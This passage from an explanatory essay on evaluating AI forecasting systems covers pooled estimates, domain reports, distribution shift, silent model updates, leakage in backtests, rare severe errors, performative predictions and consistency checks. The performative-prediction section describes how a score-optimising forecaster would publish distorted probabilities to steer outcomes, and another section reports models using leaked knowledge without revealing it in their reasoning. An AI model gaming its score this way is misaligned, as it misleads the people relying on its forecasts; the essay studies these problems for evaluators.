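In a domain where 240 of 400 predictions come true, the raw figure is also 60%, but the pooled estimate is 63%. The small domain's estimate moves much further towards the average because luck could more easily explain its result.

Pooling reduces the average error across domains, but it can hide the weakness the evaluator is looking for. If the small domain's long-run figure is 60%, the pooled estimate is 15 points too high. The risk is greatest when a domain differs in kind from the rest, for example when it is the only one with questions in Swahili. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw count next to the pooled estimate. For 12 out of 20, the raw 95% interval is wide, running from 39% to 78%.

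More flexible methods allow for results that don't cluster around one average. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) combines several beta distributions to represent a mix of easy and hard tasks. Its estimates from five trials per task closely followed those from 80 trials. That could save an evaluator many repeated runs, but it doesn't reduce the need for new questions. NIST recommends considering mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each system. These models often give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions about the data.

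### What a domain report should contain

This invented report covers a system that always gives a probability of either 80% or 20%. Each question is about a different event, and the scores cover only the questions the system answered.

| | Economics | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 520 | 200 |
| Questions answered | 500 | 120 |
| Base rate | 45% | 10% |
| Brier score | 0.176 | 0.110 |
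| Brier score for always stating the base rate | 0.248 | 0.090 |
| Improvement on the base rate (95% interval) | 0.07 (0.05 to 0.09) | −0.02 (−0.06 to 0.02) |
| 80% forecasts that came true (95% interval) | 156 of 200 (72% to 83%) | 4 of 10 (17% to 69%) |
| 20% forecasts that came true (95% interval) | 69 of 300 (19% to 28%) | 8 of 110 (4% to 14%) |
| Calibration error | 0.026 | 0.150 |
| Discrimination | 77% | 64% |

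The system's better Brier score for health is misleading because few of the health events happened. Always stating 10% would have scored better than the system did, though that difference could be due to luck. The calibration figures are more conclusive because they show that both of the system's probabilities were too high. Replacing them with the observed frequencies would lower the Brier score to 0.082, only slightly better than always stating the base rate, because the system is poor at telling which health events will happen.

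The system also declined 40% of the health questions but only 4% of the economic ones. If it skipped the hardest health questions, its record makes it look better than it is. To compare it with a rival that answered everything, the evaluator could score each skipped question as if the system had forecast the base rate from earlier data.

A full report would also give the number of separate events, an interval for discrimination, and the rule the evaluator used to choose the domains. It should identify the worst domain and give the number of domains the evaluator compared.

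Official guidance supports parts of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, measure its components separately, and check whether a benchmark has enough questions to detect the differences that matter. Interpreting the results is outside its scope.

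NIST covers more of the statistics. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026 with a section on analysing and reporting results, and a February report from NIST explains how to calculate intervals. That report's main measure is accuracy, so evaluators who follow it would still have to add measures of calibration and discrimination.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the laboratories' own reports that they checked. Users also can't learn from a net score, like the one in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, how often a model's 80% claims come true in their own field.

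Laboratories could let users calculate this by publishing the domain, stated probability and outcome for every test question, along with a label showing which questions are about the same event. They could keep the text of the questions private so that future models can't train on it.

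## When does a good record fail to support the next prediction?

Judging a system's next forecast by its record assumes that the system has not changed, that the question is of the same kind as before, and that the world still works the same way. Even if a frequency can guide a single choice, as it seems to in Peirce's card example, it must still apply when the choice is made.

### When the world changes

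Suppose a system has made 1,000 forecasts at 80%, and 800 have come true. Then a new government abandons the old one's policies, and only 30 of the system's next 50 forecasts at 80% come true. Its overall record is still 79%. But only 60% of the last 50 came true, and if 80% were still the right figure, a result that low would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times. An evaluator should therefore report recent forecasts separately, over a period chosen in advance. A shorter period reveals a change sooner but gives more false alarms.

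New outcomes can show that events the system gives an 80% chance now happen 60% of the time, and its forecasts can then be corrected. But no correction can restore lost discrimination, the ability to rank likely events above unlikely ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that after an extreme shift in the difficulty of biomedical questions, a model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

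Milder shifts do less damage, but they can still change which method is best. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method that was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than unadjusted token probabilities on unfamiliar mathematics. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to state their confidence more accurately. The models' calibration also improved on science and trivia questions, though clear errors remained.

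A shift can make a system too cautious as well. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set confidence thresholds for answering on one set of multiple-choice questions and applied them to another. The threshold was so strict for two of the models that they answered nothing. The usual remedy is to reset the threshold with examples from the new set, but that did not work between two sets of open trivia questions.

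### When someone replaces the system

Developers replace models often, and a newer model isn't always a better forecaster. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, without news or search. On questions that resolved after June 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 had a worse Brier score (0.192) than the older Opus 4.1 (0.183). The difference is small, but chance wouldn't easily explain it. Geopolitics was the older model's best category, at 0.102, and the newer model's worst, at 0.229. Some of that gap is probably luck, because it was the largest of nine categories and there were only 34 geopolitical questions. Even so, anyone who had picked Opus 4.1 for its geopolitical record would have needed to test Opus 4.6 from scratch.

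Users at least know about a replacement when the new model has a new name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but many customers use a general name that the company can point to a newer model. The name "deepseek-chat" has stayed the same since May 2024, while DeepSeek has replaced the model behind it several times. Only two companies publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one in the published tests.

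*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The study did not measure forecasting, but it shows that a system's behaviour can change substantially while its name stays the same.

A change of tools or prompt can also make an old record obsolete. When Karkar and Chopra gave models recent news articles, accuracy rose in some subjects and fell in others. The models sometimes gave too much weight to rumours or the latest events, and sometimes departed from the question's definitions.

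Customers can reduce the risk by using a version labeled with a specific date and testing each update before adopting it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block an update until it meets set standards. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every version on two sets of requests, one that stays the same and one that is new and deliberately different.

Part of a predictive system may still work after another part changes. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate program to estimate a model's confidence and found that the program still helped after the model was trained further. It helped less consistently when the further training had caused larger changes in how the model reasoned.

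For forecasting, a permanent set of test questions has a further problem. Its questions eventually resolve, and newer models may have learned the answers.

### Tests that contain the answers

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often backtest a forecaster by asking it about past events as if they were still in the future. The result is useful only if nothing reveals the outcomes to the forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways they can be revealed.

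The choice of questions can reveal the answers. For example, a question written in 2021 might ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A forecaster tested in 2025 who knows that the question has already resolved can deduce that the answer is "no". In one well-known dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way. Questions written from news reports after the events can be even easier, because the news mostly covers things that happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

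Search is a larger problem. Developers usually restrict a search engine to pages dated before the forecast, but pages change after their publication date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked this for about 390 resolved questions. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page directly revealed the answer. One question from 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a 2016 article whose text didn't reveal the answer, but a list of related stories next to it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

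They then gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions.

| Pages given to the model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages with no later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with strong or direct leaks | 0.108 |

The leaks made a forecaster that was hardly better than always predicting 50% look excellent. Leaks would probably inflate the score less in an ordinary backtest, because all 93 questions in this test had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the last condition left out every harmless page.

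Leaks can also matter more than the choice of model. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 300 past questions. GLM-5 scored 45 out of 100 without search and 72 with a date-restricted search. It scored 56 when another model also removed results that seemed to contain information from after the cutoff date. Across the four models, this filter lowered scores by 13 to 16 points, more than the 11 points separating the best and worst of 27 configurations in the main test. The filter also removed some legitimate pages, such as schedules of future events, so leaks may not explain the whole drop. In an audit of 10,000 filtered results from the main test, 1.37% still contained later information.

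A model may also know the outcome from its training, and telling it to ignore what it knows does not solve this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that instruction on nine models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* and found that it removed only 48% of the gap between the models' scores on events before and after their training ended. The earlier events might have been easier to predict, so the researchers compared two models on questions from late 2024, whose answers DeepSeek-V3.2 could have learned in training but GPT-5.1 could not. DeepSeek scored better, with a Brier score of 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither could have known.

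Models trained to reason step by step had larger gaps than the other models, but they mentioned later events in barely 1% of their explanations, so reading their reasoning did not expose the problem.

The best remedy is to ask about events that have not happened yet, as ForecastBench does. When that would take too long, Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test. They also treat a model's release date as the safe limit on what it knows, since some models know about events after their official cutoff. For search, El Lahib and colleagues recommend using copies of web pages saved before the outcome. A backtest without these precautions is weak evidence about future forecasts, however many questions it contains.

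### Rare errors that do great harm

Suppose a system checks 10,000 drug doses and has an average Brier score of 0.05. It states with 99% confidence that one dose is safe, and that dose kills the patient. The penalty for this error is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but without it the average would still have been 0.0499. The system could offset the penalty by raising its confidence from 70% to 99% on 11 other doses that were in fact safe. The log score is hardly more sensitive, since the error changes its average by less than 0.0005.

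Paleka and colleagues show that an average score can also undervalue skill at predicting rare events. In their example, half the questions are about events with a 50% chance and half are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others has a Brier score of 0.125. A second forecaster knows nothing about the rare events but improves their Brier score on the common ones from 0.25 to 0.15. Their overall score is about 0.10, which ranks higher because lower Brier scores are better. A town would still want the first forecaster if the rare events were dam failures.

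Weighting each error by its harm corrects the ranking when the test contains the harmful errors, but most tests won't contain them. If a system makes a fatal error once in 10,000 cases, a test of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing none, and then the weight given to fatal errors doesn't affect the system's score.

A test that finds no severe errors therefore supports only a modest claim about their rate. If an evaluator finds none in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 cases without a severe error, the true rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 300 severe errors at a hospital group that checks 100,000 doses a year. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases without a severe error.

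High-stakes uses therefore need limits on the harm a single error can cause. A hospital can require a pharmacist to approve every dose above a fixed maximum, whatever the system's confidence. This will delay some correct prescriptions, but it guards even against errors that no test has found. Evaluators can also deliberately test many dangerous cases, but should report those results separately because such cases are much more common in the test than in ordinary use.

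Statistical methods can help decide when a system should answer. Conformal risk control, which produced the confidence thresholds that failed to transfer between question sets, uses test examples to keep the expected error rate below a chosen level. This limits only the average, so it does not rule out an error on any particular question.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The case for proper scoring rules assumes that a forecast does not affect the event it predicts. John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. This assumption fails when a newspaper predicts a run on a bank and its readers withdraw their money in response. Computer scientists call forecasts that affect the predicted event performative.

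Suppose a system publishes the probability that a charity appeal will reach its target, and donors prefer to give to appeals they expect to succeed. If the system publishes p, the true chance becomes 0.3 + 0.5p. The published probability matches the true chance only at 60%, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

| Published probability | True chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
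| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The system gets its best expected score by publishing 100%, which is 20 points too high. A forecaster usually cannot change how uncertain an event is, but this system can. The error adds 0.04 to the expected score, but publishing 100% also lowers the part due to uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.16.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when forecasts can affect outcomes, every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes gives a better expected score to another forecast than to the only honest one. Under fairly mild assumptions, an honest forecast other than 0% or 100% almost never has the best expected score. If moving the forecast by one percentage point moves the true chance by half a point, the forecast with the best expected Brier score can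 be wrong by up to 25 points.

When publishing a forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast can also be accurate. In one model of a bank run, publishing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would make that the actual chance. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, even though a run is far less likely after the first. Lower Brier scores are better, and publishing 100% would lower the expected score to 0.054 by making a run about 95% likely. A system that optimised its expected score would therefore predict that a run was certain.

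A system may have earned a good score on questions where nobody read its forecasts, so they could not influence the outcomes. That record is weak evidence that its forecasts about a bank will be accurate when all the bank's customers read them.

Several repairs exist, but all have drawbacks. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules under which the best-scoring report is as close to honest as desired, provided the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit. These rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with one might forecast badly near 50%. The researchers also prove that no proper scoring rule can guarantee such closeness when there are three or more outcomes.

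Another repair is to train the system on outcomes without rewarding it for changing them. In the charity example, if the system first forecasts 100%, the appeal succeeds 80% of the time, so training moves the forecast to 80%. The true chance then falls to 70%, and the next forecasts are 70%, 65% and 62.5%, approaching 60%. This training leads to an honest forecast, but if there are several, the one it reaches depends on the starting forecast. In the bank example, starting at 50% leads to 10%, and starting at 70% leads to 90%.

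Someone choosing between policies may ask for a forecast of what each would achieve, and the forecaster can then influence the choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making several forecasters compete, so that one gains only what another loses. It also cites an earlier solution, in which the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen. This gives forecasters a reason to be honest, but the decision-maker must sometimes adopt a bad policy. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

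Evaluators can also keep some forecasts sealed until the outcome is known and score only those, so that the forecaster gains nothing from influencing events. But if the appeal has a 50% chance of success when nobody sees a forecast, publishing a correct sealed forecast of 50% would raise the chance to 55% and make the forecast slightly wrong.

### Questions that will not resolve for years

An evaluator cannot score a forecast for 2040 now, but can check whether it is consistent with the system's other forecasts. The probabilities that a treaty will and will not be in force in 2040 should add up to 100%. If they add up to 120%, at least one of them is off by 10 points or more, whatever the true chance is. Other checks involve more than two forecasts. If the system gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election, and a 40% chance of passing a certain law if it wins, it should give a 20% chance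 that the party does both.

Paleka and a second team tested whether such checks predict accuracy (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*). They ran ten kinds of check on forecasters built from 2024 models and compared the violations with Brier scores on resolved questions. The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and a worse Brier score, with inconsistency measured as the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against the forecasts.

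| Check | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| An event, a second event if the first happens, and both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The simplest check was a poor guide on news questions, while the one involving conditional probabilities worked well on both sets. With another measure of inconsistency, the combined correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.66. These figures are imprecise because they come from at most 14 forecasters, several of them versions of the same model. Better models may also be better at both forecasting and staying consistent. General ability doesn't seem to fully explain the link, though, since errors on a broad knowledge test correlated with the Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38.

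The researchers also tried forcing a forecaster to be consistent. This made it more consistent on the checks they used, but neither its accuracy nor its results on other checks reliably improved. A small example shows why. If a system gives 60% to both an event and its negation, changing both to 50% lowers the total Brier penalty by 0.02 whether or not the event happens. But if the event does happen, the new forecast for it is worse than the old one.

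In September 2026, Li, He and Li (*Beyond Calibration*, 2026) compared Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. They used 160 language and medical items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not.

The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 100%. Jev's totals were off by 6.4 points on average, about five times what its random variation would explain. Qwen's were off by 12.2 points when it wrote its probabilities down and by 29.3 points when the researchers read its token probabilities. In 196 of 480 pairs, those token probabilities were below 50% for both the statement and its negation.

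Jev did worse with three options than with two. Its separate probabilities for the three labels added up to 114% on average, or 38% per statement. Exactly a third of the statements had to be true, so this showed a calibration error without anyone checking the answers. When the researchers asked Jev to choose among the labels in a single question, its probabilities always added up to 100%. Users should therefore avoid combining probabilities from different forms of question in one decision.

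Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance passes the negation check. A system that gives each of a hundred treaties a 90% chance of surviving and a 10% chance of failing also passes, even if only 20 survive.

Consistency checks are most useful for rejecting poor long-range forecasters early, especially when the evaluator uses many kinds of check and keeps some secret from developers. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks built from questions that resolve by 2028. Once those questions resolve, evaluators can test whether consistency still correlates with accuracy over several years.
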